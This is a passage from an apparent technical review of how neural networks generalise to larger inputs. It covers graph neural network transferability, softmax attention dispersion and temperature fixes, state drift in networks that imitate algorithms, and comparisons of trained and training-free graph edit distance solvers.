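A transferable model can still be inaccurate. For example, a network that always returns zero is transferable. In one experiment, Levin and colleagues trained networks to learn a weighted density of triangles. A message-passing network that was guaranteed to be transferable did poorly because it cannot detect triangles, while a more expressive transferable network had the lowest error on large graphs.

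The guarantee also holds only for the chosen distance. In *Graph Neural Networks Are Not Continuous Across Graph Resolutions*, Koke, Shen and colleagues (2026) coarsened a dataset of small organic molecules by merging each hydrogen atom into the heavier atom next to it. A graph isomorphism network (GIN), which adds up neighbours' states, had an average error of 17 kcal/mol on molecules at the level of detail it had trained on and 658 kcal/mol on the coarse ones. A graph convolutional network's error rose from 64 to 137 kcal/mol.

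In these graphs, edges have larger weights when atoms are closer, so merging two atoms is the limit as the weight between them grows without bound. A graph convolutional network scales each edge down according to the total weights at its two ends. As a hydrogen atom approaches a heavy one, the edge between them makes up nearly all of the total weight at the heavy atom, and the scaled links between heavy atoms shrink towards zero. Merging the two atoms removes that edge and restores those links, so the output jumps. Koke and colleagues restore continuity by spreading information the way heat would spread through the graph.

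### What a random sample reveals about a large graph

Levin and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Any-Dimensional Learning by Sampling*, define the distance through random samples. To compare a graph of 50 nodes with one of 5,000, they draw k nodes at random from each, keep the edges between those nodes, and measure how much the two distributions of k-node graphs differ. The distance adds up these differences over all k, with weight 2⁻ᵏ. If the model g and the correct function f are both smooth in this distance, then

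e∞(f, g) ≤ eₙ(f, g) + s(n),

where eₙ is the largest difference between them on any input of size up to n, e∞ is the largest difference at any size, and s(n) shrinks to zero.

How fast s(n) shrinks as the number of training nodes, n, grows depends on the functions. For triangle densities and similar quantities, and for graph networks built from polynomials, s(n) is proportional to 1/n. The earlier framework of Levin and colleagues gave (log n)^(−1/4) for such densities. Going from 20 to 100 training nodes cuts the new term by 80% and the old one by only 10%. A different way of sampling, which suits zero-padding, sparse graphs and networks that add up their inputs, gives 1/√n. Ordinary sampling also gives 1/√n for transformers that ignore the order of their inputs, if they compute attention with unlimited precision, which real transformers do not. For smooth functions in general, s(n) shrinks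 much more slowly under ordinary sampling.

The term eₙ is the worst error over every possible input up to size n, so a low average error on a sample of training graphs does not bound it.

Drawing nodes at random also gives little information about sparse graphs. In a road network of 10,000 junctions with three neighbours each, a sample of ten junctions almost never contains two that are adjacent, so samples from all such networks look the same. *Learning on Random Balls is Sufficient for Estimating (Some) Graph Parameters* (Maehara and NT, 2021) describes a sampler that follows edges instead. It picks a random node, then random neighbours of that node, then random neighbours of those, for a fixed number of rounds, and repeats this from several starting points.

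An algorithm can estimate a quantity to any desired accuracy, with a number of queries that does not depend on the graph's size, exactly when the quantity is uniformly continuous in the distance that this sampler defines. Such quantities include triangle density and the local clustering coefficient, which measures how often a node's neighbours are neighbours of each other. The number of nodes, the largest and smallest degree, and whether the graph is connected cannot be estimated this way. For example, a ring of a million nodes is connected and two separate rings of half a million nodes each are not, but a small sample from either will almost certainly be a few short paths.

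Every quantity that can be estimated in this way also generalises in size, meaning that the correct answers for all graphs up to some size N are enough to construct an algorithm that is accurate on every larger graph. Maehara and NT construct it by storing the answers for a finite collection of reference graphs. They point out that training will not necessarily find such a solution. Their bound on the number of graphs needed to learn from examples is triply exponential in 1/ε, where ε is the error. Ignoring constants, the bound for an error of one third is 2²⁵⁶ graphs.

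### Local and global tasks

In *GraphUniverse*, Van Langendonck, Miolane and colleagues (2025) tested size generalisation on artificial graphs made up of communities, which are groups of nodes with similar features and connections. They trained several kinds of network on graphs of 50 to 200 nodes and tested them on graphs of 250 to 400 nodes and 550 to 700 nodes. Their generator sets the average degree separately from the size, between 1 and 5 by default, so the larger graphs did not have higher average degrees.

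Accuracy fell by only about 2% when the task was to identify each node's community. The answer for each node depends mostly on its own features and those of nearby nodes, so a larger graph mainly requires more predictions of the same kind.

The other task was to count the triangles in the whole graph. Only three networks learned it at the training sizes, and one of them, GIN, failed on larger graphs. GPS, a graph transformer, kept its performance on larger graphs. So did neural sheaf diffusion, but it ran out of memory on the largest ones. Van Langendonck and colleagues conclude that traditional message-passing networks overfit to the sizes of their training graphs.

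The random graphs in the table suggest one way this can happen. With the average degree fixed at 9.5, a graph has about 143 triangles at both 20 and 100 nodes, so each node of the larger graph is in far fewer. Message passing cannot detect that change. A network that had learned to add about seven triangles per node would be right at 20 nodes but predict about 713 triangles at 100. Degrees in the GraphUniverse graphs are more uneven, so their triangle counts grow differently, but GIN cannot detect changes in triangles per node there either. GPS may have avoided this problem because it can also receive, for each node, the probability that a random walk returns to its start, and a return in three steps is possible only if the node is in a triangle.

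In optimisation problems, the best choice at one node can also depend on choices far away. In the maximum cut problem, a ring of 1,000 nodes can be split into two groups so that every edge is cut, meaning that it joins nodes in opposite groups. A ring of 1,001 nodes can't be split this way, although the local neighbourhoods are the same in both rings. However, the best split of the odd ring leaves only one edge uncut, so the share of edges cut hardly changes.

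Le and Weber (2026), in *On Sparse Graph Limits for Neural Combinatorial Optimization*, prove that optimal values of this kind transfer between any two graphs whose degrees stay below a fixed limit, as long as the graphs have the same values for a finite set of scores. The number of scores needed for a given accuracy doesn't depend on the graphs' size. The result covers the maximum cut, the fewest clashes in a colouring, and the largest set of nodes with no edges between them, all measured per node. However, each score is the optimum of a problem on the whole graph, so it may be hard to compute. Le and Weber construct a message-passing network with fixed parameters that computes the scores on graphs with a tree-like structure, and show that in general the number of rounds must grow with the logarithm of the graph's size.

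Adding a requirement such as equal group sizes can break the transfer. An expander is a graph in which every group of up to half the nodes has many edges leading out of it. A single expander and a graph made of two separate copies of it have the same values for all of Le and Weber's scores. But the two-copy graph can be split into equal halves without cutting any edges, while splitting the single expander in half always cuts a sizeable share of its edges. This discrepancy disappears as graphs grow if deleting a small share of their edges breaks them into small pieces. Planar graphs with bounded degrees, such as a road map without bridges or tunnels, have this property.

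## How attention and repeated steps lose precision as inputs grow

A transformer can fail on a large input even when every item in it looks like the training data, because attention divides a fixed total weight among all the items. If an attention layer gives n items the scores s₁, …, sₙ, softmax turns them into the weights

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ/T) / (exp(s₁/T) + … + exp(sₙ/T)),

where T is the temperature, normally fixed at 1. The layer averages the items' contents with these weights, and a lower temperature moves more of the weight to the items with the highest scores.

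### Why the winning margin must grow

Suppose the right item's score exceeds all the others by 5 and T = 1. Since e⁵ is about 148, the right item gets 148/(148 + 15) = 91% of the weight among 16 items. Among 4,096 items it gets 148/(148 + 4,095) = 3.5%. It still has 148 times the weight of any other item, but the output is mostly an average of irrelevant contents.

For the right item to get a share p of the weight, its margin Δ over equally scored rivals must satisfy

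Δ/T = ln(n − 1) + ln(p/(1 − p)).

To keep the attention share at 91%, the margin must be 5 at 16 items, 10.6 at 4,096 and 16.1 at a million. It rises by about 2.3 with each tenfold increase in the number of items, so it must grow logarithmically.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that a transformer with a finite vocabulary cannot keep its attention concentrated on a few items as the input grows. If all scores lie within a range of width δ, no item's weight can exceed e^(δ/T)/n, where n is the number of items and T is the softmax temperature. A finite vocabulary bounds the inputs to the first layer. Each later layer applies continuous functions or takes weighted averages, so its outputs stay within bounds that do not depend on n. The range of the scores is therefore bounded too, and every weight shrinks towards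 zero as items are added.

How soon this matters depends on δ. Veličković and colleagues gave the language model Gemma 2B a file of about 4,000 tokens and found that δ averaged 5.7 across its attention heads, with a maximum of 14.8. At 5.7, a single item among 4,000 can get at most 7% of the weight. At 14.8, it could get half the weight among 2.7 million items. Some heads could therefore stay sharp on very long inputs, and others may not need to single out one item.

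Training on small inputs does little to push the score margin beyond what those inputs require. Once the right item has nearly all the attention weight, the training signal that would widen the margin fades. Larger scores also require larger parameters, which can encourage overfitting.

### Lowering the temperature

Veličković and colleagues tested a network with one attention head on maximum retrieval. Each item in a set has a class and a priority, and the network must output the class of the item with the highest priority. They trained it on sets of at most 16 items. There are ten classes, so random guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

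| Items | Ordinary softmax | Adaptive temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 128 | 89.7% | 89.9% |
| 1,024 | 53.8% | 57.7% |
| 4,096 | 22.6% | 24.9% |
| 16,384 | 12.4% | 14.0% |

The proposed fix, adaptive temperature, measures the entropy of the attention weights, which is higher when the weights are more spread out. A formula fitted to examples then converts the entropy into a temperature. For an entropy of 2, equivalent to an even split among about seven items, the temperature is 0.48. The method never raises the temperature above 1 and requires no change to the trained parameters.

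The gains in the table are statistically significant at 64 items and above, but small. The fitted temperature never falls below about 0.4, so it can multiply a margin by at most about 2.4, whereas log n grows without limit. Veličković and colleagues call the method ad hoc and note that their theorem still applies to it. Setting the temperature to zero would give all the weight to the highest-scoring item, but this makes the output worse if that item is the wrong one.

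The same formula did not work when it was added to an already trained Gemma 2B and tested on textbook algorithms written as text. Numbers in this text often span several tokens, so a head may need to attend to more than one token. When Veličković and colleagues fine-tuned the model with adaptive temperature, it did better on nearly all of the thirty algorithms than a model fine-tuned without it.

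Another approach multiplies the scores by a factor proportional to log n, so that a fixed margin grows at the required rate. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, show that the factor can also be too large. In their simplest model, each item has similarity 1 to itself and ρ to every other item, and the scores are these similarities times γ ln n. An item's weight on itself is then proportional to n^γ, and its total weight on the others to about n^(1+γρ). Below a threshold of γ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is 2 when ρ = 0.5, the others dominate and all items receive nearly the same average. Above it, each item attends only to itself, so no information passes between items.

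The log n rule depends on how the scores are distributed. If they are independent draws from a normal distribution, the critical factor is only √(log n), because the highest of n draws rises as n grows. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) describes similar failures for a single query over a random context. If the factor is too small, attention fails to separate the closest items from the rest, and if it is too large, the output reflects only the closest one.

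Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, trained a language model with 345 million parameters on texts of about 8,000 tokens and tested how well it retrieved one entry among several similar ones. At 32,000 tokens, its accuracy was 4%. Multiplying the attention scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the input length, and is only about 1.14 at 32,000 tokens, raised accuracy to 97% without retraining. At 128,000 tokens, accuracy rose from 0% to 48%. The model had evidently kept much of its ability to pick out the right entry, but without the correction its attention was spread over too many tokens to do so.

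In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) replace softmax with a function that gives exactly zero weight to items scoring below a threshold. Adding irrelevant items can then leave the other weights unchanged. A version that also adjusts scores for input length stayed above 60% on maximum retrieval at 4,096 items.

Zero weights reduce accuracy when the threshold excludes items the task needs. In copying sequences 16 times as long as those in training, softmax was 99.4% accurate, while the sparse function with a fixed temperature was only 0.2% accurate. The sparse function matched softmax when its temperature was adjusted for length. No method that Vasylenko and colleagues tested could sort sequences eight times the training length.

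### Correct scores that a soft reading hides

A model that fails on large inputs may have learned the wrong attention scores, or it may have learned good scores but lost precision because softmax spreads weight across too many candidates. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) distinguishes these cases by keeping a network's parameters fixed and changing only how the scores are used. At zero temperature, the network uses only the highest-scoring candidates. If accuracy recovers, the network had ranked the candidates correctly.

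Mohsenvand distinguishes three failures. In dispersion, attention weight spreads over too many candidates. In resolution, the scores are too coarse to rank close candidates. In carried error, a network's state drifts as it repeats the same step.

The test for dispersion uses the card game SET. Each card has four attributes, such as colour and shape, with three possible values each. Three cards form a set if, for every attribute, their values are all the same or all different. The network must decide whether any two cards on the table complete a set with a given card. Each pair of cards on the table is a candidate, so 8 cards give 28 candidates and 364 cards give 66,066.

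Mohsenvand first set a layer's parameters by hand, for a version with six attributes, so that any errors could come only from the temperature. The best temperature for 8 cards led to errors at 48 cards and above, and the best one for 32 cards led to errors at 256 and above. When the temperature decreased in step with the rising logarithm of the number of pairs, the layer was right on every deal up to 364 cards.

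Six networks trained on tables of 8 cards averaged 72.0% accuracy at 364 cards, and three of them did no better than chance. The same parameters averaged 99.8% when read at zero temperature. Multiplying the scores by 2, 4 and 8, which is equivalent to lowering the temperature, raised the average to 83.1%, 98.7% and 99.7%. The networks had learned a ranking that worked on tables 45 times larger than any in training, and most of the errors came from the soft reading at the original temperature.

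A network for maximum retrieval lost correct comparisons in a similar way. It compared each item's priority with every other item's and chose the item beaten by the fewest rivals. The best item should have a count of 0 and the runner-up a count of 1, but the network used a soft count, in which each comparison contributes a number between 0 and 1, and the average contribution differed between classes by 0.001 to 0.003. A difference of 0.002 adds up to 0.03 over 15 rivals but to about 8 over 4,095, far more than the difference of 1 that should separate the top two items.

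After training on sets of at most 16 items, this network was correct on 42% of sets of 4,096 items. With the temperature set to zero, so that each comparison counts as exactly 0 or 1, the same parameters were correct on at least 99.96% of sets at every size tested, in all ten training runs.

### Scores too coarse for small gaps

Mohsenvand retrained the ordinary softmax network that Veličković and colleagues had used on the same task, and it was right on 17.6% of sets of 4,096 items. Setting the temperature to zero at test time raised this only to 36.3%, so the wrong item had the highest score most of the time. The retrained copies did worse than the published network, by up to 18.5 percentage points at some sizes, so they are better evidence of why the network fails than of how often.

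Within each class, the scores rose with priority, but each class also had a small fixed offset, between 0.002 and 0.006 of the range of priorities. With 16 random priorities between 0 and 1, the top two are about 0.06 apart on average, so an offset of 0.003 rarely changes the winner. With 4,096 items, the average gap is about 0.00024 and roughly twelve other items lie within 0.003 of the top, so the network often chooses an item because of its class.

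A simulation using only the offsets predicted the networks' accuracy at zero temperature to within half a percentage point on average. Training on 16 items rarely penalises such small offsets. The counting network avoids them by comparing the priorities directly, so it could recover and this one could not.

Language models can also attend sharply to the wrong place. Hu and colleagues compared two models that each read a limited number of text blocks. From 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, the entropy of their attention changed by only 0.15 and 0.22, compared with 1.66 for a model with full attention. The two block-reading models used the same position encoding, but on the retrieval task one kept an accuracy of about 90% while the other fell from 58% to 10%. The weaker model ranked a block containing the needed text first in at least one layer for 32% of the relevant passages at the training length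 and 7% at 32,000 tokens. Its ranking was already poor at the training length and got worse even though the entropy of its attention changed little.

### Drift from loop to loop

Networks that imitate an algorithm often apply the same block of computation many times, and larger inputs usually need more repetitions. If each repetition passes a state made of real numbers to the next, small errors in that state can build up. Mohsenvand tests this with depth-first search, which follows one path through a graph as far as possible before backtracking. For each node, the network must identify its parent, the node from which the search first reached it.

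The margin is the true parent's score minus the highest score of any other candidate. On graphs of 64 nodes, it was about 15 at the depths seen in training but fell to between −0.6 and 4.4 deeper in the search. When the margin is negative, a wrong candidate has the highest score, so choosing the highest score gives the wrong parent. Three training runs got 96.6%, 76.0% and 87.6% of the parents right.

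For comparison, Mohsenvand trained a block that rebuilds its state in every loop from the input and a set of yes-or-no results. It named every parent correctly in all three runs. This block also handled the nodes' positions differently, which could also have affected the result. But a version that kept the original treatment of positions still had a margin of 9.1 at depth 63, compared with 10.0 near the start, which suggests that carrying real numbers between loops caused most of the loss of margin.

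Drift can also undo correct answers. Mohsenvand tested three trained networks on a map of 250 towns. For each town, the networks had to identify the town just before it on the shortest route from the start. Their accuracy peaked at 53.6%, 62.0% and 89.2% after 2, 3 and 19 loops respectively, but fell to 23.2%, 10.8% and 54.0% after 80 loops. The networks could not avoid this decline by stopping early, because the farthest town was 63 roads from the start and they needed many loops to reach it.

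### Premature floods

Supervising every step does not necessarily prevent this kind of failure. In *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*, Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026) studied breadth-first search, which starts at one node of a graph and reaches nodes one edge away in the first step, two edges away in the second, and so on. They trained a recurrent graph network with hints, which are training targets for an algorithm's intermediate states, in this case the set of nodes reached after each step. The training set had 6,000 graphs of at most 16 nodes.

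Six of 23 training runs produced a model that matched every hint on all 6,000 graphs but failed on graphs that were both deep and dense. These were chains of up to 64 groups of 16 nodes, with all the nodes in a group joined to each other. Each of the six models was exact for some number of steps and then marked nodes as reached before the search could have reached them. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi call this a premature flood. One model made its first error of this kind at step 16 and had marked all 1,024 nodes by step 17.

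The hints could not prevent the state from drifting slowly towards "reached" because the training graphs were too shallow. In 99% of them, the search finished within five steps. Only 156 of the 61,200 training nodes were reached later, so training barely penalised this drift.

To find where the error was, Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi reset the models' hidden state to zero every four steps but kept the record of which nodes had been reached. This repaired five of the six models, so the hidden state was carrying the error. The sixth flooded by step five, too soon for the resets to help.

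Each node's degree, an input that breadth-first search does not need, triggered the floods. Degree averaged about 5 in training and never exceeded 15, whereas every node in the chains of 16-node groups has at least 15 neighbours. Chains of 8-node groups caused no floods, even though they were up to 83 steps deep, so depth alone was not the cause. Fixing the degree input at 8 for every node made all the models exact on every test set.

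A model might instead have learned to count steps and to flood, or mark everything as reached, after a certain number. To check, Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi gave the models a typical degree input at first and then switched to the true one. One model flooded at step 16 when it had the true input throughout, and at step 40 when it had the typical input for the first 32 steps. In the second case, a model that counts steps should have flooded at step 33, immediately after the switch, and a model affected only by high degrees should have flooded at step 48, 16 steps after it. Three of the six models behaved as if only high degrees changed their state, three fell in between, and none met the criterion for counting that the researchers had set in advance.

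Leaving out the degree input removed all the failures, as did adding 200 dense graphs to the training set. However, 15 of 23 runs without the degree input failed on the deep, dense graphs when the network summed neighbours' states instead of averaging them. A sum also grows with the number of neighbours, so the hidden state can receive values outside the training range. Some of these models flooded, and others marked nodes too late or never.

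High degrees do not explain every flood. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi also trained the standard models from SALSA-CLRS, the benchmark that supplied their task. These models have no degree input and do not sum over neighbours, yet four of the 25 runs that fitted small graphs well still flooded. The flooding began at nearly the same step on sparse mazes as on dense chains, and the reason is unknown. One of the four runs flooded at step 18 or 19 on 199 of 200 graphs from the benchmark's deepest test set. That is the benchmark's only test set in which every search lasts beyond step 18, so a flood this late could easily go unnoticed on the others.

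## Graph edit distance: trained predictors against a training-free solver

*Computing Approximate Graph Edit Distance via Optimal Transport* (Cheng, Yan and colleagues, 2024) compares a supervised model, GEDIOT, with a training-free solver, GEDGW, on the same large graphs. GEDGW has no training size to exceed, so the comparison should indicate how much of a trained model's difficulty with large graphs comes from the size of its training graphs.

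Both look for a matching, which assigns each node of the smaller graph to a different node of the larger one. A matching determines a list of edits: one relabelling for each matched pair with different labels, one insertion for each unmatched node, and one insertion or deletion for each edge that exists in only one of the graphs. The edit distance is the smallest number of edits over all matchings. Counting the edits for one matching is quick, but two graphs of 10 nodes have 3.6 million possible matchings, and two graphs of 20 nodes have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸.

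### GEDIOT: learned costs and optimal transport

GEDIOT first uses a graph neural network to compute a state for every node in three rounds of message passing. It then combines the states of each pair of nodes, one from each graph, into a learned cost between −1 and 1. A low cost means the two nodes are probably a good match.

If each node were matched separately to the partner with the lowest penalty, two nodes could get the same partner. GEDIOT avoids this by using optimal transport, which minimises the total penalty across all pairs. Suppose that node a has a penalty of 0.1 with x and 0.2 with y, and node b has a penalty of 0.1 with x and 0.9 with y. Both have their lowest penalty with x, but the best matching pairs a with y and b with x, for a total of 0.3, compared with 1.0 for pairing a with x and b with y.

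The Sinkhorn algorithm computes a soft version of this matching. It turns each cost C into a weight exp(−C/ε) and alternately rescales the columns and rows of the weight table until every row and column sums to 1. In the example, the best matching gets 99.9% of the weight when ε = 0.05 and 67% when ε = 0.5, so ε works like the temperature in softmax. GEDIOT learns ε during training and does five rounds of rescaling. When the graphs differ in size, an extra row with zero costs absorbs the unmatched nodes.

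To predict the distance, the model multiplies each cost by its weight and sums the results to get a score w₁. Another part of the network compares summaries of the two whole graphs and produces a score w₂. A sigmoid function converts w₁ + w₂ into a number between 0 and 1, which is the predicted distance as a fraction of the maximum number of edits. This maximum is defined as the larger node count plus the larger edge count. Training requires the correct distance and a correct matching for every pair of graphs.

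### GEDGW: minimising the number of edits directly

GEDGW has the definition of edit distance built in. It first adds isolated dummy nodes to the smaller graph until the two graphs have the same number of nodes, and then minimises

Σ Mᵢₖ πᵢₖ + ½ Σ (Aᵢⱼ − Bₖₗ)² πᵢₖ πⱼₗ.

Here πᵢₖ is 1 if node i of the first graph is matched with node k of the second, and 0 otherwise. Mᵢₖ is 1 if the two nodes have different labels or one of them is a dummy, and 0 otherwise. (Cheng and colleagues' formal definition reverses these values, but their worked example uses the values given here, as the objective requires.) Aᵢⱼ is 1 if an edge joins i and j in the first graph, and Bₖₗ is defined the same way for the second. The first sum counts node edits and the second counts edge edits. The factor of ½ corrects for counting every edge twice, once in each direction.

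For example, take a path of three nodes, 1–2–3, and a triangle. All the nodes have the same label, so M is zero everywhere, and the triangle's nodes are interchangeable, so every matching gives the same result. The entries for 1–2 and 2–3 agree. Nodes 1 and 3 are joined in the triangle but not in the path, so the entries (1, 3) and (3, 1) contribute 1 each. Half of their sum is 1, which is the correct distance, because adding one edge turns the path into the triangle.

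Finding the best π with entries of 0 and 1 is as hard as the original problem. GEDGW therefore allows fractions, as long as every row and column sums to 1, and improves π in steps. In each step, it replaces the objective with a linear approximation, finds the matching that minimises the approximation, and moves π towards that matching until the true objective stops falling. In the example, if every entry of π starts at ⅓, the objective starts at 7/3. Moving a fraction γ of the way towards any matching lowers it to 7/3 − (4/3)γ², so a full step reaches the correct answer of 1.

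On larger graphs, the steps can end at a solution that no small change improves, even though a very different matching would need fewer edits, so GEDGW's answers are approximate. Bommakanti, Vonteri and colleagues (2024) show in *EUGENE* that, unless P equals NP, there is a fixed percentage of error that every polynomial-time algorithm for edit distance exceeds on some pairs of graphs.

GEDIOT has a different limitation because it does not compute its predicted distance by comparing edges. Message passing cannot distinguish a ring of six nodes from two separate triangles, so GEDIOT must predict the same distance between those two graphs as between two identical six-node rings. The true distances are 4 and 0, respectively.

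### Results without a size shift

Cheng and colleagues used three datasets. AIDS contains molecules and Linux contains graphs of computer programs, all with at most 10 nodes. IMDB contains networks of actors who have appeared in films together, with up to 89 nodes. GEDIOT was trained on the full range of sizes in each dataset.

Both methods can return either a number or a list of edits. To get a list, they search the matchings with the most weight in π and keep the one that needs the fewest edits. GEDHOT, a hybrid, runs both and takes the smaller number or the shorter list. The table gives the mean absolute error and, in brackets, the share of exact answers.

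| Dataset and output | GEDIOT | GEDGW | GEDHOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS, number | 0.581 (49.7%) | 1.247 (41.2%) | 0.484 (59.3%) |
| AIDS, list of edits | 1.266 (49.9%) | 0.829 (53.2%) | 0.440 (71.2%) |
| Linux, number | 0.034 (97.2%) | 1.198 (48.1%) | 0.026 (97.9%) |
| Linux, list of edits | 0.114 (95.4%) | 0.591 (72.2%) | 0.033 (98.4%) |
| IMDB, number | 0.584 (65.3%) | 0.818 (83.0%) | 0.506 (69.9%) |
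| IMDB, list of edits | 3.638 (82.0%) | 0.374 (93.2%) | 0.254 (95.0%) |

GEDIOT is far better than the training-free solver at predicting the distance on the small graphs of AIDS and Linux. On AIDS, this advantage disappears when both methods have to produce a list of edits. GEDIOT can predict a distance well without finding a matching that achieves it, and 26% of its predictions on AIDS were lower than the true distance, so no matching could achieve them.

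Its results on small graphs may also be inflated. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Generalization of Neural Graph Edit Distance Models* that the standard datasets contain duplicates, so the same graph can occur in both the training and test sets. This could help a trained model but not GEDGW.

On IMDB, GEDGW gave the exact edit distance for 83.0% of pairs and GEDIOT for 65.3%, even though GEDIOT's training had included large graphs. GEDIOT still had the lower mean error, because GEDGW's errors were fewer but larger. They averaged up to 4.8 edits per pair it got wrong, compared with 1.7 for GEDIOT.

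On IMDB, the hybrid GEDHOT produced the best edit lists of all the methods, but its distance estimates were exact less often than those of GEDGW alone. This is because GEDHOT keeps the smaller of two results. Every edit list is valid, so the shorter one is always at least as close to the true distance, but the smaller of two estimates may be an underestimate.

### Training on at most 10 nodes

To test size generalisation, Cheng and colleagues trained new copies of the supervised models on IMDB pairs with at most 10 nodes per graph and tested them on pairs of larger graphs. GEDGW had the highest accuracy, at 80.7%, only slightly below its 83.0% on IMDB as a whole. The supervised models did worse when trained only on small graphs than when trained on all sizes. Among those trained on small graphs, GEDIOT still did significantly better than GEDGNN, an earlier supervised model without the transport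 step.

The size shift evidently made the trained models worse, but it does not fully explain why GEDGW was more accurate, since GEDGW was already ahead on IMDB when GEDIOT had trained on all sizes. The trained models' decline is also not just due to the graphs being new. When neither graph in a pair had been in the training set but the sizes were the same, GEDIOT's accuracy fell from 49.7% to 44.5% on AIDS, from 97.2% to 96.1% on Linux, and not at all on IMDB.

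GEDIOT's design suggests three possible causes, which Cheng and colleagues did not test separately. One is the structure of the IMDB graphs, each of which contains one actor and everyone that actor has worked with. The actor's node is joined to all the others, so every large graph has a node with more neighbours than any node in the small graphs. Yehudai and colleagues proved that under this condition a network can fit all the small graphs and fail on all the large ones.

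Another possible cause is that w₁ is a sum over nodes, while the target is a fraction. Suppose the average cost per matched node is −0.2 and w₂ is zero. With 10 nodes, w₁ is −2 and the sigmoid gives 0.12. With 89 nodes, w₁ is −17.8 and the sigmoid gives almost zero, although the nodes match equally well on average. A network trained only on small graphs does not learn to correct for this.

The third cause would affect GEDIOT even if it trained on large graphs. Its prediction must be within half an edit of the true distance to round correctly. For graphs with 10 nodes and 20 edges, the maximum distance is 30 edits, so the predicted fraction of that maximum can be off by at most 1.7 percentage points. For graphs with 89 nodes and 1,467 edges, the highest counts in IMDB, it can be off by at most 0.03 percentage points.

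Another experiment suggests that training on graphs of the same size as the test graphs is not always enough. Cheng and colleagues generated graphs of 50, 100, 200 and 400 nodes, in which a few nodes have most of the connections, and made 500 training pairs and 500 test pairs at each size. GEDGNN's lists of edits were about three times the labelled length at every size, while the relative errors of GEDGW and GEDHOT were close to zero.

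### How the large pairs got their labels

An exact algorithm labelled the pairs with at most 10 nodes. For each larger IMDB graph, Cheng and colleagues made 100 copies and applied random edits to each, at most 5 for graphs of up to 20 nodes and at most 10 for bigger ones. They used the number of edits as the label, which is too high whenever fewer edits would turn one graph into the other. For example, deleting edge 1–2 from the path 1–2–3 and adding edge 1–3 gives a label of 2, but the true distance is 0 because the result is also a three-node path, with node 3 in the middle.

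GEDGW's results suggest that some IMDB labels are too high. Its answer was never below the exact label on AIDS or Linux, but was below the label on 6.4% of IMDB pairs. This is not proof, because fractional matchings can in principle give a lower value than any real matching. If the labels are too high, GEDGW's true accuracy on large graphs could be higher than 80.7%.

A bigger problem for the size comparison is that each small pair consists of two actors' networks, whereas each large pair consists of one network and a slightly altered copy of it. A model trained on small pairs is therefore tested on graphs that are both larger and much more similar to each other, and the experiment can't separate the effect of size from that of similarity.

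Cheng and colleagues partly addressed this by making test pairs with more edits, from 10% to 50% of the number of nodes. GEDGW again had the lowest error and the highest accuracy. But even at 50%, a 20-node graph differs from its copy by at most 10 edits. The labels may also be less accurate, because with more random edits it is more likely that a shorter sequence of edits connects the two graphs.

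### Stronger models and training without labels

*DiffGED* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also uses supervised training and does better than GEDIOT. It trains a network to recover a correct matching from a randomly corrupted one. To solve a new pair of graphs, it starts from many random matchings, uses the network to clean up each one in several steps, and returns the shortest resulting list of edits. Because the starting points differ, it is less likely to get stuck near one poor solution.

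*Towards Unsupervised Training of Matching-based Graph Edit Distance Solver via Preference-aware GAN* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) trains the same kind of network without labels. Its method, GEDRanker, stores the best matching found so far for each training pair and trains the network to recover it. This alone would often teach the network poor matchings, so a second network learns to rank matchings by how few edits they need, and the first is also trained to produce matchings that the second ranks highly. The weight on this search for better matchings falls to zero halfway through training. On AIDS, the search raised accuracy from 65.4% to 92.6%.

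With all methods returning lists of edits, and the trained ones having trained on all sizes, the results were as follows.

| Method | AIDS: exact answers | IMDB: exact answers | IMDB: mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffGED (supervised) | 98.0% | 94.6% | 0.937 |
| GEDRanker (unsupervised) | 92.6% | 94.0% | 1.019 |
| GEDGW (training-free) | 53.9% | 93.9% | 0.349 |
| GEDIOT (supervised) | 53.5% | 84.5% | 2.822 |

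GEDGW is far behind the two newer models on small graphs, but the three are almost equally accurate on IMDB. Its lead over GEDIOT on IMDB therefore does not extend to supervised methods in general. No results show how DiffGED would do on large graphs after training only on small ones.

Huang and colleagues attribute GEDGW's lower mean error on IMDB to labels that are too high, since a method is penalised for finding a list shorter than the label. This can't be the full explanation. The large pairs have labels of at most 10, so a shorter list can miss the label by no more than 10 edits. GEDRanker missed 6% of the labels, so shorter lists can account for at most 0.6 of its mean error of 1.019. At least 0.4 must come from lists longer than the label, and the same calculation gives about 0.4 for DiffGED, so both models must sometimes return lists that are much too long.

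Unsupervised training lets a model train directly on large graphs. Huang and colleagues trained GEDRanker on pairs of different large IMDB graphs, for which no labels exist. On new pairs of this kind, its lists averaged 140.14 edits and GEDGW's averaged 140.28, a difference of 0.1%. GEDRanker took 0.19 seconds per pair, not counting training, and GEDGW took 0.40. Because GEDRanker was trained on large graphs, this experiment doesn't test generalisation to larger sizes. It does show that the labelled large pairs, which differ by at most 10 edits, are unusual.

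EUGENE, the method of Bommakanti and colleagues, is training-free like GEDGW. It minimises ½‖AP − PB‖² plus the cost of the node edits, where A and B are the two graphs' tables of edges, P is the matching, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. This equals GEDGW's objective for a definite matching when every edit costs 1. The two objectives differ for soft matchings, where EUGENE's is convex, so the search cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best.

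However, the best soft matching may be uninformative. For the ring of six and the two triangles, an even split gives a value of 0, although the true distance is 4. EUGENE therefore adds a penalty on fractional entries and gradually increases it. This pushes P towards a definite matching but makes the objective non-convex again. Bommakanti and colleagues report that EUGENE was consistently more accurate than 11 earlier methods on seven datasets. They also argue that neural methods generalise poorly to larger graphs because their training pairs have at most 25 nodes.

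### Exact answers for graphs of up to 71 nodes

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues published a benchmark that removes the doubt about labels. It covers 11 collections of graphs, including molecules, proteins, social networks and computer programs, with no duplicates. It contains the 1.9 million pairs that an exact solver finished within 300 seconds each, so it favours easier pairs. The table compares six of the collections, with percentages calculated from the numbers of graphs and solved pairs.

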